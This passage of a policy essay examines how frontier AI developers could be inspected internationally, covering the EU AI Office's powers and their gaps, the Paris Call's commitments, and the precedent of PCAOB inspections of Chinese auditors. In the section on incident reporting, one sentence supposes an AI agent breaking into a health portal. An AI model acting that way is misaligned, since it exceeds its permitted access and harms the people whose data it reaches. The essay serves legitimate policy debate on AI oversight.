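The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not use its powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed on a version in May 2026. The agreed version mainly postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later, and does not postpone the AI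 Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Four months is too short to judge how well the AI Office uses these powers, since contested cases take much longer. The Commission opened a case against the social media platform X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it two years later. In January 2026, the Commission opened another case under that law over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot built by X's sister company xAI. It also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. A similar order would make it riskier for an AI developer to delete records before an inspection.

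The AI Office's oversight also has gaps. The AI Act excludes models used only for defence or national security, and mostly does not apply to models that developers use only internally. Its rules on general-purpose models give officials no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The EU could therefore also remain unaware of an alarming result from a model that never reaches a European customer.

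### Why a UN body could not copy these powers

The AI Office can demand documents from an American company because it wants to sell in the EU. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, and a foreign developer of a general-purpose model normally has to appoint a representative there. If the developer refuses to pay a fine, national courts can enforce the fine against its European assets, and the Commission can order the model off the market.

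The UN cannot shut a developer out of a market or collect a fine from it, but its Security Council can order states to change their laws. In 2004, for example, it required every country to stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such an order. The United States and China, the two most important host states, could therefore block any order about their own developers.

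A developer can also escape EU law by leaving the market. In 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold some new models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Few companies would give up European revenue altogether, but some might delay a release there or offer a weaker version.

European lawmakers could lend the EU's power to an international body by accepting its evaluations as evidence or letting its staff help the AI Office examine a model. Sharing what the AI Office learns would be harder. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it, but a UN inspectorate is not a national regulator. The EU might have to amend the Act before the AI Office could show such a body a developer's test results.

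The European Commission backed the September call for control of frontier AI, so it has some sympathy for the idea. But it also has reason to be cautious, because passing American companies' secrets to the UN would worsen an existing conflict with the United States. American officials already accuse the EU of censoring American companies, and in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

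### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, researchers and company executives to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

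The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make voluntary promises to their own government but not to this group of foreign governments.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository. This would make developers easier to compare, and an international body could run the framework and repository without entering a laboratory. The Call mentions the existing network of national AI testing institutes, which Belfield wanted to turn into a working organisation.

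Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise applies to models that the EU's rules mostly don't cover. But the Call gives no outsider the right to test whether the shutdown works.

The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few evaluators test its models on its own terms could reasonably claim that it need not change anything.

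In a firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the American government, which has not signed and relies mainly on companies to police themselves. The commitment would have more effect in the EU, where the AI Office can already enforce the law.

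The Call's wording on incidents is also cautious. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agreed that progress on incident reporting and verification was urgent. But it only recognises "the value of" sharing timely information about serious incidents, and suggests exploring whether a new mechanism would help. It sets no deadline. If another agent broke into a health portal and the developer took three months to tell the government, it would be hard to show that the developer had broken a commitment.

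The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are fair. The Call does not create a monitor or set any consequence for a company that breaks a promise. But it gives an NCP or a journalist a list of public promises to compare with the companies' conduct, and it shows that some governments and developers can agree on a text without the United States and China.

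### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

Reluctant host states sometimes change their minds. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever the firms are. For more than a decade, China refused to allow full inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrets. American inspectors therefore could not check the audits of Chinese companies such as Alibaba, even though American investors could buy their shares.

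In 2020, the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which had shares listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That December, the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies faced this threat.

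China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022, about 20 months after the law passed. The agreement let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete audit papers, keep the information they needed and interview the staff involved. They had a form of managed access to some sensitive material, such as personal data, which they could view but not copy.

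More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. In November 2023, after further investigations, the PCAOB fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7.9 million, partly because PwC staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

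The threat had little force against companies that were willing to leave, though. Two weeks before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could therefore let inspectors into audit firms while keeping some of its most sensitive companies out of their reach. A developer that works closely with its country's military might similarly leave a foreign market rather than accept inspectors.

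The PCAOB's demand was also limited. Its inspectors checked whether accountants had done their jobs, not how Alibaba's technology worked. China could meet the demand without changing its political system or accepting that its companies had done anything wrong. An AI inspector who asked only for incident records and test logs would be making a similar request.

The PCAOB succeeded because it answered to the government that controlled access to the stock exchanges, and a neutral body probably would have failed. An international inspectorate would need one or more governments to threaten loss of market access on its behalf.

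### Who could make such a threat over AI

The United States could probably use this kind of leverage on China again. Chinese developers want more advanced American chips than they can legally buy, and Washington could offer to allow sales to companies that admitted inspectors. But China would almost certainly ask for inspections of American laboratories in return, and the Trump administration has ruled out anything that looks like global governance.

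China also has some leverage over the United States. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as motors and electronics. Wu reports that the two governments were still discussing the supply at their September summit. China has used this leverage to bargain over trade, and nothing in its public position suggests that it wants to use it to bargain over AI inspections. But if both countries agreed to open their laboratories, an international inspectorate would be well suited to the work, since neither country would trust the other's staff.

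The Netherlands and Japan could in theory put pressure on AI developers through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. Both governments, which appear on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, could block sales to factories whose chips went to developers that rejected inspectors. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. Blocking sales would also punish chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea for the choices of companies in California.

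The EU is the most plausible backer because it already has the law and the customers. A threat to block only new frontier models would be more credible than a threat to ban every American model, because a full ban would hurt Europe too. The EU could announce that, starting in two years, it would allow new frontier models onto its market only if their developers had admitted inspectors from an approved international body. Customers could keep the models they already used and would have time to find another supplier, while a developer that refused would lose more with each new generation it could not sell.

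The American law on Chinese auditors worked in much the same way. It gave China three years to comply, which gave investors time to prepare and Chinese officials time to negotiate. An EU rule would need a similarly long grace period, but AI developers release several generations of models in two years.

The EU would also need allies, because the United States could respond with tariffs or more visa bans. If Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom adopted the same rule, staying away would be much more expensive for a developer, and the American government would have to retaliate against several of its closest partners at once. None of these countries has proposed such a rule, though they have agreed to much vaguer language in Paris.

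The United States, China and the European Union may have their next opportunity to back such a body in 2027, when the United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, to which all three belong. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, report that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The G20 has no inspectors, and because it usually works by consensus, the United States could block a common position. The other members could still agree on what to require before buying the next generation of models.
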